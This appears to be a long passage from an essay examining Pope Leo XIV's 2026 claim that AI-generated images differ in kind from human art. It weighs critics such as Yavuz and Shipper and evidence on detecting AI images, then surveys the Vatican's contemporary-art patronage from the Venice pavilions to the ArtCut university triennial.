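Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit and the undersecretary of the dicastery that organised the October meeting, had already defended the view at length in the July/August 2026 issue of Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine. He starts from a question that Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher asked in 2021, whether AI should win the Oscar if it wrote the best screenplay of the year. Spadaro grants that it might win, and that the script might be faultless and even moving, but he doesn't think it would be art in the full sense. He writes that a work of art carries "a biography,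 a desire, a wound", whereas the work of an algorithm "answers to no one, risks nothing, loses nothing".

This is more definite than "spark", so it is easier to test. A lot of art seems to have been made with little personal sacrifice. Rubens ran a large workshop in Antwerp, where assistants painted copies of his pictures for sale, and some of those copies now hang in museums. Spadaro could correctly answer that even a bored assistant has a biography, but then the wound is a fact about the painter's life and may leave no trace in the painting.

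In Catholic Connect's *Vatican Stamp Artist of Pope Leo XIV Reflects on Sacred Art* (2026), the Spanish painter Raúl Berzosa, who designed the Vatican's stamp for the first anniversary of Leo's election, argues that true *sacred* art requires the human soul. This claim is narrower than Leo's claim about art in general, and easier to defend. Painting a Madonna can be an act of devotion, and if devotion is part of what makes the picture sacred, a program without devotion can't supply that part.

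Leo's idea that two things can look the same and yet differ in kind has support in secular philosophy. In 1964 the philosopher Arthur Danto saw an exhibition of Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes*, plywood boxes painted and printed to look like supermarket cartons of soap pads. Danto concluded that no visible difference explains why Warhol's boxes are art and the cartons are packaging. He didn't think human origin explained it either. It couldn't, because people made both, and the carton's designer, James Harvey, was himself an abstract painter. Danto thought the difference came from the history and theory of art, which let people take Warhol's box as a statement about something. They could presumably do the same for an AI picture.

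Artists have also tried to take themselves out of their work. John Cage composed *Music of Changes* in 1951 by tossing coins, so that his own taste would not choose the notes. Spadaro grants that artists have often tried this, but he argues that somebody always chose to do it and took a risk, so the author's disappearance itself worked as a signature. This is a good argument, but an artist who deliberately hands her work over to an algorithm can also use it, which Spadaro may not want.

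The coins Cage tossed to compose his music had no spark, but nobody concludes that the music isn't art. To get from "algorithms lack the spark" to "the picture is not art", Leo must also assume that nobody else involved in making the picture put a spark there. He doesn't state or defend this assumption, and Shipper and Yavuz both attack the argument at this point.

### Artists learn from other people's pictures too

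A more common objection to the technical step is that human artists also learn from images that others made. Michelangelo drew copies of figures by Giotto and Masaccio when he was young, and if a debt to other people's pictures disqualified a work, it would disqualify the Sistine ceiling too.

Leo had in effect answered this in May. The encyclical calls machine learning "a form of statistical adaptation", which can be very effective but "does not imply inner growth", and contrasts it with the way people change over time through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity. The reply is only partly convincing. When Michelangelo copied a figure and corrected the line of a shoulder, he was reducing an error, much as a training program does. But he could also draw on experience outside pictures, while an image generator has only pictures and the words that came with them. Masaccio painted Adam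 and Eve leaving Paradise in shame, and anyone who copied them could compare the painted shame with shame they had seen or felt. The people who first drew animals on cave walls had seen many animals but had no earlier drawings to learn from.

Even this difference is smaller than it looks, since many of those pictures are photographs, which record the world as well as somebody's view of it. In *Art-Free Generative Models*, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on a collection from which they had removed paintings, drawings and other graphic art, then gave it a handful of works in one artist's style. People who compared the results judged them about as good as the output of models trained on huge amounts of art. So a generator can imitate a style from very little art, although it still needs a great many photographs taken by other people.

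A robot with a camera could learn solely from pictures it had taken itself. The phrase "images created by others" would then not apply to it, but Leo would hardly conclude that the robot was an artist. This is another sign that his argument depends on the spark rather than on the origin of the training pictures.

The origin of the pictures matters more as a question of fairness, and some artists who use AI have tried to deal with it. Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, a married couple based in Berlin, are among the best known. In *Herndon & Dryhurst's "Starmirror" @ KW Institute for Contemporary Art*, Kremen describes their work with Public Diffusion, an image model trained only on a collection of about 40 million pictures that are in the public domain or that their makers have released for anyone to use. For an earlier project, The Call, the couple recorded choirs to train AI models that sing.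 "Let's turn the production of training data into art instead," they say in *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst*, the exhibition page of the London gallery Serpentine. The Call also included a data trust, an arrangement meant to share power between the singers and the people who use the models, according to the introduction to the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist's interview with the couple for Art Basel.

Since the singers consented, an illustrator who objects to companies using pictures without permission would have much less to complain about here. Consent should make no difference to Leo's claim that art and machine output differ in kind, because it can't give an algorithm a spark. But the project changes where one might look for the art. Herndon and Dryhurst treat collecting the voices, setting the rules and inviting the singers as part of the work, and people do all of that.

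The critic Kremen was not persuaded, calling the pictures in the Berlin show "endless pastiche". Kremen thought the artists took more care over their systems than over images or scores. One part of the show used AI to produce endless variations on a music drama by Hildegard of Bingen, who later inspired the Vatican's 2026 pavilion. Kremen called this closer to mockery than respect because it removed her "holy dedication and soul", and asked how training an AI choir is any more communal than singing in an ordinary one. Kremen's review made a complaint similar to Leo's months before his speech.

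### Shipper: only people using machines produce anything

Dan Shipper objected that people produce things using machines, and that machines produce nothing by themselves. On this view, Leo compared art with a category that has nothing in it, since somebody wanted every AI picture that exists. Shipper can agree with Leo that the machine has no spark and say that the person supplies it.

Shipper is right that a person is always involved, but that person may have had very little to do with the picture. Someone who sells posters online can now set up an AI agent to look up popular search terms every night, write prompts based on them, generate five hundred pictures and put them on sale. The seller is using a machine, as Shipper says, but has never seen most of the posters and did not intend any of them to look the way they do.

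Leo's phrase "what a machine can generate" describes those posters rather well, so some images do belong in his category, though there may be far fewer than he supposes. The category's limits depend on how much of a picture has to come from a person, which Shipper's reply doesn't address.

### Yavuz's open letter

*An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art* (Yavuz, 2026) seems to be the longest reply by an artist who works with AI. The Art Newspaper published it on 27 October. Sarp Kerem Yavuz introduces himself as a French Turkish artist, writer and curator who studied in Ohio and Chicago, and hopes for a dialogue "between two Midwesterners". He is also artistic director of the Contemporary Istanbul Foundation and writes a monthly column on art and technology for the newspaper.

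By August, Yavuz (2026) was already tired of hearing that digital art isn't proper art. His column *At the Venice Biennale, collateral exhibitions embrace the possibilities of digital art* mentions accusations that it is "hypercommercialised, labourless, or worse". He also criticises his colleagues, complaining that most presentations of digital art overwhelm their audiences with "pre-emptive conceptual defenses" and commercial ambitions.

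In the letter, Yavuz quotes the X post and accuses Leo of positioning the Church as "anti-AI". He says Leo has drawn a stark line between human artists and artists who use AI, and that this "creates a false dichotomy". He writes that judging AI without acknowledging what it takes to create with it is as reductive as dismissing Christianity because of Leviticus 20:13, a verse that prescribes death for sex between men.

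The "anti-AI" charge is as mistaken here as it was in the headlines. Clarence-Smith's *The first American pope has emerged as one of the most lucid critics* quotes a 2025 post on X in which Leo wrote that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in "the divine act of creation". Leo contrasted art with what a machine can generate, not one group of artists with another.

Still, Yavuz has found a real gap in the speech. Leo's dichotomy is false because it leaves out work that a person makes with an AI model. Yavuz makes such work, so he can't tell from the post which side he is on, though he has some reason to suspect it is the wrong one.

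Yavuz argues that people have used tools to make art for thousands of years and that AI is the latest in a line that began with the brush. He adds that artists often use AI to expose its biases and failures, although he doesn't think a work has to comment on itself to deserve recognition.

History shows that people are bad at guessing which tools are compatible with art. In 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire dismissed photography as a refuge for painters too untalented or too lazy to finish their studies, and he wanted it to remain a humble servant of the arts and sciences. Few people would agree with him today. But other objections to new tools may be right, and an image generator differs from a brush in an important way. A painter using a brush has to decide whether a snowy field has a fence, while a generator asked for a snowy field will fill in the fence, the light and any footprints. In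 this respect the generator resembles a hired illustrator, and we don't usually credit an illustrator's drawing to the customer who ordered it.

Yavuz could reply that we credit film directors and architects with work that other people carry out, because they specify so much and reject most of what comes back. Leo praised cinema in November 2025 as the work of many people. So the comparison with tools doesn't settle whether the user of a generator is more like a customer or a director, because that depends on what the user does.

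Yavuz next cites the photographer Richard Mosse, who took portraits of guerrilla fighters in eastern Congo on infrared film, which the US military developed in the 1940s to detect camouflage. Living plants reflect a lot of infrared light and appear magenta on the film, so Mosse's fighters pose in a pink landscape. Green paint doesn't reflect infrared in the same way, which is why camouflage stands out. Yavuz takes the series as proof that artists can repurpose "tools of oppression".

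This example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a technology with a bad history can't produce decent art. Leo didn't say that in October, though his complaint in January about masterpieces being used as training grounds for machines comes closer. The example helps Yavuz less against the claim that art and machine output differ in kind, because the film reacts to leaves the same way every time, and Mosse chose the man, the place and the moment.

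It may help him more with the encyclical, in which Leo praised art that resists "the normalization of evil". People far from Congo had found it easy to ignore the war there, and Mosse's strange colours made some of them look again. If surveillance film can serve that purpose, there is no obvious reason a picture from an image generator couldn't.

The hardest case for Leo's claim is Jon Rafman's body of work made entirely from screenshots of Google Street View. Vehicle-mounted cameras took the pictures to map streets, presumably without artistic intention. Yavuz argues that by Leo's standard Rafman's work "might also be categorised as ontologically lacking".

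Taken literally, the speech doesn't apply to Rafman, because a Street View camera records light rather than calculating a new picture from old ones. But the camera has no more spark than an image generator. If Rafman could make art from the camera's pictures just by looking and choosing, then artists should sometimes be able to do the same with AI pictures.

A defender of Leo could say that Rafman was paying attention to somebody, because Street View shows real people on real streets. This fits Leo's description of art as a place of listening. A person scrolling through five hundred generated faces is paying attention to nobody, since none of those people exist. I think this is the defender's best reply, but painters and novelists invent people too. They draw on people they have known, and so might a woman who rejects 499 generated faces because only one looks the way her mother looked after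 a funeral.

In his letter, Yavuz agrees that AI tools can work without artistic intention or care, produce images without purpose or craft, and substitute for skill. But he points out that people also take bad photographs with automatic cameras. "We choose to what degree we control our tools," he writes, adding that plenty of people use AI thoughtfully and even masterfully.

He also objects to the belief that AI art involves no human labour, intention or craft. This is a fair answer to people who call digital art labourless. But Leo didn't mention labour in the speech, and in his view hard work wouldn't settle the matter, because forgers work hard too. Yavuz's point about intention is stronger, since intention is close to what Leo seems to mean by the spark.

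Spadaro thinks something is lost even when the user cares. He argues that creative work needs a medium that resists, and that removing this resistance destroys creativity instead of liberating it. A poet has to struggle with the limits of language, but getting a finished picture in ten seconds takes no struggle. This is a fair warning about the first picture a generator produces. But Spadaro's argument requires that the generator offer no resistance at all, and anyone who has tried to get a particular picture from one, with the hand in an exact place and the light from the left, will have met some. That struggle is different from a painter's, and maybe less rewarding.

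Yavuz treats control as a matter of degree, while Leo speaks of a difference in kind. These views contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because a difference in kind can still have borderline cases, as day differs from night despite dusk. But if Leo defends his view this way, he has to admit that his distinction is little help with the borderline cases, where serious artists who use AI do most of their work.

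### Whether the claim covers artists who direct the machine

Leo's speech can be read as being about what machines produce with little or no guidance, leaving open what an artist can do with a machine as a tool. On that reading, he and Yavuz hardly disagree.

Leo's wording allows this reading, since he spoke of what "a machine can generate" and what "algorithms" lack, and never mentioned a user. His earlier texts also support it. In January he approved of "the wise use of the powerful tools at our service", and in the passage that USCCB quoted, he accepted that AI can give "support and assistance" with communication tasks but objected to "shirking the effort to think for ourselves". Paragraph 111 of the encyclical compares software developers with artists, because both have to consider the values their work conveys. Spadaro infers from it that computer code is a creation and that the point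 is "not to refuse the machine", but to decide what kind of world to let it build.

The Vatican's choice of artists points the same way. The Holy See's press release for its 2026 Venice pavilion lists Herndon and Dryhurst among the commissioned artists, and the art magazine Ocula described them at the time as known for their influential work with AI. Obrist, who curated the pavilion with Ben Vickers, told Plaza Lazo in *Music Becomes a Bridge Between Body and World* that he saw it as a move towards collaboration, which could be "between humans and machines" as well as between people. This evidence is only suggestive, because Herndon is a composer and singer who can write a piece without AI, a curator doesn't speak for the pope, and Leo praised the pavilion's motto without mentioning the couple.

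Leo's word "urgently" is evidence on the other side. Almost every AI picture people see exists because somebody typed a request. If a request were enough to take a picture out of the category of "what is produced by machines", the category would be almost empty, and Leo would have had no reason to call the distinction urgent. The two categories in his January demand for labels don't suggest much interest in how a person used the program either.

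The Vatican's other big art project of the year also sounds less open. In *Vatican Exhibition Series Centers "Fundamentally Human" Art Over AI*, Nayyar (2026) presents the ArtCut university exhibitions as a celebration of human creativity in the face of AI's rise, and as a direct response to Leo's statement that AI systems "do not understand what they produce". Artists who use AI seem an awkward fit for this framing, though an exhibition about human creativity need not exclude them.

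Catholic parishes may show AI-generated art without waiting for Rome to settle the question. In *AI Jesus*, Kayser-Bril (2025) describes visiting a church in Salzburg that was showing hundreds of short videos of furry animals, which the Austrian artist Philipp Timischl had made with OpenAI's Sora and ChatGPT. Kayser-Bril thought the exhibition did "not exactly fit" the Vatican's guidelines on AI. The exhibition was local and took place a year before the speech, so it isn't evidence of Leo's view, but a parish priest might now want guidance on such cases.

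The narrow reading therefore fits Leo's words and his earlier texts better than the idea that he condemned all art made with AI. It is harder to defend if it exempts people who type a line and take the first result, because his remarks on "unthought thoughts" and buried talents were about people like that. It is more plausible for an artist who shapes a picture over weeks, but Leo hasn't said that such an artist's work is art, so this is a guess about what he would answer.

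Leo didn't say where human work ends and machine output begins, but the US Copyright Office has had to decide. In a January 2025 report, it concluded that written requests alone don't give users of the available systems enough control over the result to count as its authors. Copyright does protect a person's own drawing if it remains visible in the output, and a person's creative selection, arrangement or alteration of AI material. The office gives little weight to effort. It refused to register Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, unless he gave up any claim to the parts that AI had generated, even though he said he had gone through at least 624 requests and revisions to make it. The office's test is close to Yavuz's idea of degrees of control, although he would probably require less control. But the office decides ownership without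 judging whether a work is art, and it also registers wallpaper patterns and advertisements.

### Whether people can tell the difference

People often can't tell whether a machine generated a picture. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca et al., 2025), more than 12,500 people took an online Microsoft quiz that asked them whether images were real or AI-generated. They were right in 62% of about 287,000 judgements, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They did best with portraits of people and worst with landscapes. An AI detector that Microsoft was developing got more than 95% right, so software may be better than people at the task Leo called urgent.

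That quiz was mostly about photographs. The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, tried the same thing with art. About 11,000 people tried to sort fifty pictures in a range of styles into human and AI work, and the typical score was 60%. The two pictures that participants most often chose as their favourites were both by AI, even among the 1,278 who said they loathed AI art.

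Alexander's participants were mostly readers of his blog, and he left out AI pictures with obvious flaws, so his test doesn't show how people do with an average AI picture. It is more informative about carefully selected pictures, which are what an artist or a dishonest seller would offer. Generators have improved since both tests, so viewers would probably do worse now.

A score of 60% is even less useful than it sounds. Suppose an exhibition has 100 pictures, ten of them by AI, and a visitor is right 60% of the time about both sorts. The visitor will correctly identify six of the AI pictures but will also mistake 36 of the 90 human ones for AI, so only one in seven of the 42 suspected pictures is really by AI.

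None of this refutes Leo, since two things can differ in kind even when nobody can tell them apart, like a real banknote and a perfect counterfeit. A score of 100% wouldn't prove him right either, because it would only show that AI pictures have recognisable traits, as Rubens's pictures do.

The results matter much more for his appeal to distinguish human art from machine output. If looking isn't enough, people need information about how a picture was made, such as an artist's sketches, earlier versions of a file, or a label. Labels also affect how people judge a picture. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments, with a total of 2,965 participants, that varied whether pictures were labelled as made by a person or by AI. Participants valued pictures less when they were labelled as AI-made, even if they couldn't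 otherwise tell them apart from human work. Pictures labelled as human-made also seemed more creative when shown next to ones labelled as AI-made.

Leo might take some comfort from this, since it suggests that many people already care where a picture comes from. But it doesn't show that they are right to care, since people also enjoy wine more when they think it was expensive.

Another result from the same study is worse for Yavuz: participants marked pictures down even when they believed that a person and an AI had made them together. A label with only two categories would group a month of careful work with the five hundred posters, and the experiments suggest that viewers would hold that label against the artist. A third category for collaborations would be more accurate, but it might not help the artist much.

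## The Vatican's work with living artists, from the Venice pavilions to December 2026

Vatican officials had been commissioning contemporary art for exhibitions for fifteen years when Leo XIV asked for a renewed alliance with artists. In 2011 they asked 60 painters, architects, film directors and others for works to mark the sixtieth anniversary of Benedict XVI's ordination as a priest. Speciale (2013), in *Vatican revives its ancient patronage of the arts*, describes this as their first attempt. Leo did not set terms for the alliance, so these projects are the best evidence of what it means in practice.

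### The first Venice pavilion, 2013

Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, who had promoted Benedict's 2009 meeting with artists, was also responsible for the Holy See's first pavilion at the Venice Biennale. Its theme was the first eleven chapters of Genesis, and Antonio Paolucci, director of the Vatican Museums, curated the exhibition. A small committee led by Ravasi and Micol Forti, the Museums' director of contemporary art, picked the artists, according to Artsy's *Pavilion of the Holy See* (2013).

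The Milan group Studio Azzurro made an interactive video installation about the creation of the world. The Czech photographer Josef Koudelka showed the world's ruin in black-and-white panoramas of places damaged by war and industry, and the American painter Lawrence Carroll addressed its renewal in works made with salvaged materials. In Studio Azzurro's piece, prisoners traced their family trees back towards their origins, according to a brochure from the Vatican Museums. The museums later gave the group its own room, which held the first video art in their galleries.

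Ravasi spoke of "a renewed, modern patronage" in the Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza stampa per illustrare la partecipazione della Santa Sede* (2013). It was modern in that the patron gave up a good deal of control. Church officials did not approve the designs, and the artists did not have to be Christian, according to Maclean's' *Jesus is my art patron*. A Renaissance pope who ordered a fresco would normally have chosen the subject and paid for the work. Ravasi chose the subject, but sponsors, chiefly the oil company ENI and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, covered the whole cost, which Speciale put at nearly $1 million.

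He didn't ask for crucifixes or altarpieces, though he said that art for worship would eventually become an aim. The Biennale's president, Paolo Baratta, said at the same press conference that it was certainly not the venue for an exhibition of sacred art. Baratta also worried that the flood of images, and the new technical means of using them, might weaken people's ability and desire to question a work of art. Leo made much the same complaint about noise in October 2026, but Baratta was speaking in 2013, before image generators could have been the cause.

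Some Catholics thought the Vatican should not take part in the Venice Biennale. Riva (2013), in *Vaticano alla Biennale come farsi del male* (roughly, "The Vatican at the Biennale, or how to hurt yourself"), described the Biennale as, to most eyes, a great machine of propaganda and power. Riva saw bewilderment, and often desecration, in works from Marcel Duchamp's urinal to the tins that Piero Manzoni labelled as his own excrement, and asked what the Vatican could say in such company. Duchamp had submitted the urinal to an exhibition in New York, so the complaint was as much about modern art in general as about Venice.

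The Vatican returned to the art Biennale in 2015 with three young artists but skipped it in 2017, according to Disegno's *Catholic Taste*. It also took part in Venice's architecture exhibitions, held in alternate years. In 2018 ten architects built chapels in a garden on the island of San Giorgio Maggiore, and in 2023 Álvaro Siza oversaw an orchard. The magazine Arquitectura Viva describes these projects as cultural diplomacy.

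### The women's prison on Giudecca, 2024

Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, who had led the Dicastery for Culture and Education since 2022, put the next art pavilion in a working prison. As commissioner, he appointed two curators, Chiara Parisi of the Centre Pompidou-Metz and Bruno Racine of Palazzo Grassi in Venice, according to the dicastery's *Holy See Pavilion* (2024). The exhibition, "With my eyes", ran from 20 April to 24 November 2024.

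Parisi and Racine wrote in e-flux's *With My Eyes* (2024) that they had invited artists for their affinity with the theme, whatever their religion. One of the artists they invited to work for the Vatican was Maurizio Cattelan, whose 1999 sculpture shows John Paul II struck down by a meteorite. In 2013, Speciale called the sculpture probably the best-known case of contemporary art that Catholics found offensive.

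Visitors had to book at least 48 hours ahead, go through the prison's entry checks and hand over their phones. Three of the roughly 80 inmates who took part in the project then showed them round, a visitor wrote for the Catholic movement Communion and Liberation (2024). Cattelan had painted the soles of two dirty bare feet on the outside wall. Inside, visitors saw lava slabs on which Simone Fattal had written the inmates' poems, portraits Claire Tabouret had based on their family photographs, and a sign by the duo Claire Fontaine that translates as "we are with you in the night". Marco Perego showed a short film he had shot in the prison with the actress Zoe Saldaña and 21 inmates.

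Tolentino de Mendonça gave his reasons in the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the Holy See Pavilion* (2024). He said that digital technology was making the human gaze more remote and indirect, and that people who see with their own eyes are "not spectators, but witnesses". So the dicastery was already contrasting art with screens a year before Leo's election. But the cardinal was talking about how people look at the world, while Leo's claim in October 2026 was about how pictures are made.

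Francis visited on 28 April 2024, becoming the first pope to attend the Biennale. Intesa Sanpaolo, one of the 2013 sponsors, was the main partner for the 2024 pavilion under an agreement that also covered the 2025 and 2026 pavilions. The bank did not state the amount in its announcement.

The harshest criticism in the art press was about the involvement of inmates. *The Vatican's Pavilion at the Venice Biennale*, in Artnet News, says the idea had seemed "more than usually grotesque" and, after a visit, asks what the women would get out of it. Liri Longo, a former head of a cooperative that organises craft workshops in Venetian prisons, said that involving people properly takes much longer than a month and that the project "was imposed on the people in the prison". Giulia, an inmate who acted in Perego's film, had no chance to see it before the public did.

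Giulia nevertheless called the film beautiful, and another guide, Silvia, welcomed the art as a break from the monotony. Their praise is weak evidence, since an inmate may not feel free to complain to a journalist inside a prison. Saldaña answered that Venice had hosted a huge event every two years without anyone once discussing these women. That is a fair defence of going there, but it doesn't show whether the women were better off afterwards.

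After Longo spoke in April, the artists kept working with the inmates. The Holy See Press Office's *Workshops and daily guided tours continue at the Holy See Pavilion* (2024) describes voluntary workshops on movement and writing, a newspaper supplement that Cattelan made with the women, and a dance that Bintou Dembélé had planned for them in September behind closed doors. Artnet News had also complained that nobody had made a lasting commitment to the women. The dicastery remained interested in prisons, but its next project was in a different one, in Rome.

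### The gallery on Via della Conciliazione

The Dicastery for Culture and Education's *Contemporary art in prison* (2024) announced an art programme on the theme of hope for the Jubilee of 2025. In the same year the dicastery opened Conciliazione 5, a gallery on the avenue that leads to St Peter's Basilica. The gallery is just under 300 square feet, but thousands of pilgrims and tourists walked past its large window every day during the Jubilee. These details come from the National Catholic Register's *First Woman to Lead the Vatican’s Arts Academy*, a profile of Cristiana Perrella, the museum director who later attended the October audience.

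The gallery was Tolentino de Mendonça's idea, and Perrella curated its first year. She said he asked her to work on art about hope that was in touch with social issues, rather than on religious art. The first exhibition, from February to May 2025, consisted of Yan Pei-Ming's 27 large watercolour portraits of inmates, guards and staff at Regina Coeli, one of Rome's most notorious prisons. On the opening night, the organisers projected the portraits onto the prison's outer wall while some of the sitters and their families watched.

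Later in the year the gallery showed Adrian Paci's sculpture of a man carrying a roof on his shoulders, and then abstract paintings by Vivian Suter, who works outdoors and lets rain, animals and falling fruit mark the canvas. Rain, like an algorithm, has no human spark, yet Tolentino de Mendonça called the exhibition a "nonconformist and truly jubilant journey". The dicastery evidently doesn't think a person has to make every mark in a work of art, although Suter herself decides to leave the canvas outside and keep the result.

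By May 2026 the British painter George Rouy was showing a painting with an accompanying sound work there, and Donatien Grau, who runs the contemporary art programme at the Louvre, was curating the Vatican's programme. Harris (2026), in *Sound-based Holy See pavilion opens at Venice Biennale*, quotes Cristiano Grisogoni of the dicastery as saying that Yan and Suter would show work in 2027. Both had already exhibited there, so either they are returning or the years are mixed up in the quotation. Grisogoni also said that Leo was "following the path started with Pope Francis".

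### "The Ear is the Eye of the Soul", 2026

The dicastery commissioned new works from 24 artists for its 2026 pavilion, according to The Holy See. Tolentino de Mendonça was again the commissioner, and Hans Ulrich Obrist and Ben Vickers curated it with Soundwalk Collective, a group of sound artists. The pavilion opened to the public on 9 May and closed on 22 November.

Most of the pavilion was in a walled garden belonging to the Discalced Carmelites, an order of friars. Visitors wearing headphones walked among the herbs as one piece ran into the next, with a composition by Brian Eno giving way to poetry by Patti Smith, Harris reports. The garden also had an instrument that turned its plants' electrical activity into sound, according to La Biennale di Venezia's *Holy See*. Smith had inaugurated the pavilion on 8 May with *Sonic Prayer*, in the Carmelites' church, before a small number of guests,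 according to Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Venice Biennale* (2026). The curators told the magazine Arts of the Working Class that they chose sound because people have to experience it directly, while visual art in the garden would have put too much between visitors and the experience.

The second venue was Santa Maria Ausiliatrice, a complex founded in 1171 as a hospice for pilgrims. The Mexican architect Tatiana Bilbao's studio and MAIO Architects had made its repair into the Vatican's 2025 architecture pavilion. E-flux's *The Holy See Pavilion at the 19th Venice Architecture Biennale* presents that repair as care for communities as well as for the building. Both firms exhibited again in 2026, while the restoration continued. Visitors could also see an archive on Hildegard of Bingen, which the pavilion's organisers had developed with Sister Maura Zátonyi and the St Hildegard Academy. The dicastery's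 two years at the site came closer to what Longo had wanted at the prison.

Barone names Intesa Sanpaolo as the main sponsor in *The Vatican brings Hildegard of Bingen to the Biennale*. The bank's three-year agreement did not extend beyond 2026, so the next pavilion will need a new agreement. In *‘Most poets have other jobs’* (2026), the British weekly The Tablet called the Vatican's contribution the "widely acknowledged best offering" at the Biennale. As a Catholic paper, The Tablet is not a neutral judge, but Harris also wrote in *A modern Tower of Babel?* (2026) that the exhibition had opened to critical acclaim.

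It isn't clear from the official lists what Herndon and Dryhurst contributed to the pavilion, or whether they used AI to make it. The plant instrument is a clearer case of a machine at work. Soundwalk Collective designed it, but nobody decided which sound a particular leaf would produce at a given time, so the pavilion Leo praised in October included sounds that no person had composed. The instrument wasn't an image generator, and it didn't draw on other people's recordings.

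An earlier exhibition was more explicit about AI. In November 2024, three Taiwanese artists showed work made with machine learning, virtual reality and other technologies at Taiwan's embassy to the Holy See. The National Catholic Register reported that cardinals tried the virtual reality headsets and that the Dicastery for Evangelization, a separate Vatican department, had added the exhibition to the Jubilee's cultural calendar. The listing, made under Francis, was a modest endorsement, but the Vatican was willing to advertise art made partly with AI.

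### ArtCut, the triennial at seven universities

The Dicastery for Culture and Education's largest project of 2026 was ArtCut, the Catholic Universities Art Triennial, announced in August. The dicastery commissioned exhibitions at seven Catholic universities on the theme "Exercises in Empathy" and appointed Nuno Crespo, who directs the School of Arts at the Portuguese Catholic University, as chief curator. The opening dates and artists below come from its *ARTCUT/ Catholic Universities Triennal*.

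| City | University | Opening date in 2026 | Artists or groups listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | Pontifícia Universidade Católica do Rio de Janeiro | 27 August | 7 |
| Santiago | Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile | 3 September | 20 |
| Bogotá | Pontificia Universidad Javeriana | 9 September | 13 |
| Boston | Boston College | 23 September | 9 |
| Milan | Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore | 6 October | 4 |
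| Lisbon | Universidade Católica Portuguesa | 12 October | 30 |
| Luanda | Universidade Católica de Angola | 29 October | 21 |

The entries add up to 104, the number of artists Crespo gives in Boston College's *Art Cut*. Two artists appear in two cities each, so there are 102 different names. Not all of them are alive; the Portuguese painter Amadeo de Souza-Cardoso, in the Lisbon exhibition, died in 1918.

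The dicastery's announcement ties the triennial to *Magnifica Humanitas*, quoting Leo's statement in paragraph 99 that AI systems may simulate empathy but "do not understand what they produce". It says the triennial seeks to deepen the debate on "safeguarding what is fundamentally human". Smithsonian magazine's *Following Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical, the Vatican Announces a New Art Triennial* reports that Tolentino de Mendonça said insisting on human empathy becomes "an act of hope" when people delegate even emotional processes to algorithms.

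The project is older than the encyclical, although that article's title suggests otherwise. The Universidade Católica Portuguesa's *Nuno Crespo appointed Chief Curator of the first Art Triennale* (2025) dates from 30 October 2025, more than six months before Leo signed the encyclical, and credits the idea to the cardinal. Grisogoni also described the triennial to Harris in early May 2026, before anyone outside the Vatican could read *Magnifica Humanitas*. The dicastery probably used the encyclical to present exhibitions it had already decided to hold.

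Boston College's exhibition began with an invitation from Tolentino de Mendonça, made through James F. Keenan, a Jesuit and vice provost at the university. In Boston College's *Empathy and accompaniment*, Keenan explains that the university wanted something distinctively Jesuit and chose "Accompaniment", or walking alongside somebody, as its version of the theme. Sheila Gallagher, an artist who teaches there, curated the exhibition with at least one colleague. It ran in a room of the Burns Library until 15 November.

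Gallagher's selection included nine photographs by Lisa Elmaleh, who travelled along the US-Mexico border and volunteered with aid groups there. One shows four nuns in Nogales. The Franciscan friar Sidival Fila contributed sculptures made from old textiles and wooden beams, and the Passamaquoddy basket maker Jeremy Frey contributed a video. The selection also included Sonia Gomes, who twists and knots discarded cloth, and the late Corita Kent, a former nun who made Pop art. Both had featured in the Giudecca pavilion two years earlier.

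The strangest work was *Final Meals* by the Chicago group Lucky Pierre. Since the early 2000s, the group has recreated the last meals requested by prisoners executed in Texas and filmed people eating them. Boston College showed an eight-hour extract from 122 hours of video, and the group planned to cook with volunteers in October for people who work in prison ministry. The work isn't decorative, and its length fits Leo's hope for art that slows the gaze.

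Boston College's *Exercises in Empathy*, which describes the works and materials, mentions no use of AI. Elmaleh's picture of the nuns also gives Leo's view some support. An image generator could make a convincing photograph of four nuns at a border, but the nuns would not exist, so Elmaleh could not have met them. That matters a great deal for an exhibition about keeping people company, but less for art in general, because painters can also invent their subjects.

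The dicastery published only the artists' names for the other six cities, not their works or materials, so the official list doesn't show whether any of them used AI. Nayyar's photographs include four works from Lisbon. Two date from 2013 and 2019, before the public had capable image generators, and the other two from 2024 and 2025. No work in ArtCut is known to use AI, but the announcement doesn't forbid it.

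The dicastery's announcement doesn't say who paid for ArtCut. In *The Art of Shaping the Future*, the host university in Lisbon used the exhibition to appeal to donors, so the universities may have had to raise some of the money themselves. Sources also disagree about when the closing exhibition in Venice will take place. The dicastery's announcement places the whole project in 2026 and 2027, but Boston College puts the finale in 2028, and Catholic Culture's *Vatican announces series of contemporary art exhibitions at universities* says the triennial will end in February 2028.

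Crespo calls the triennial a "moral laboratory" and a "School of Empathy" that can resist a growing dehumanisation. He doesn't say how anyone would find out whether visitors had become more empathetic.

### What followed the October address

Leo spoke about art again on 10 October, eight days after he met the artists. He was receiving the Bizot Group, an association of directors of large museums, including Tristram Hunt of the Victoria and Albert Museum and Max Hollein of the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Museums are the sort of "cultural institutions" he had included in his alliance, so the meeting was a chance to say what he wanted from them.

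He seems to have talked about theology instead. Catholic Culture's *Art is an imitation of God’s work, Pope tells museum directors* reports that he described art as people imitating God by shaping matter and giving it "a transcendent meaning". He also said the Church has understood art "not as mere aestheticism, but as a means of proclaiming the Gospel through beauty". The published extracts don't mention AI or an alliance.

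This helps a little to explain the "spark" that Leo had left undefined. John Paul II also compared the artist to God, and if human beings make art because God made them in his image, a machine lacks the spark for a religious reason as well as because it lacks experience. But the speech of 10 October fits less well with what Leo had told the artists on 2 October, because it treats art as a means by which the Church speaks rather than a place where it listens. Leo can hold both views, as Paul VI's appeal in the first speech already suggested, but his emphasis changed noticeably.

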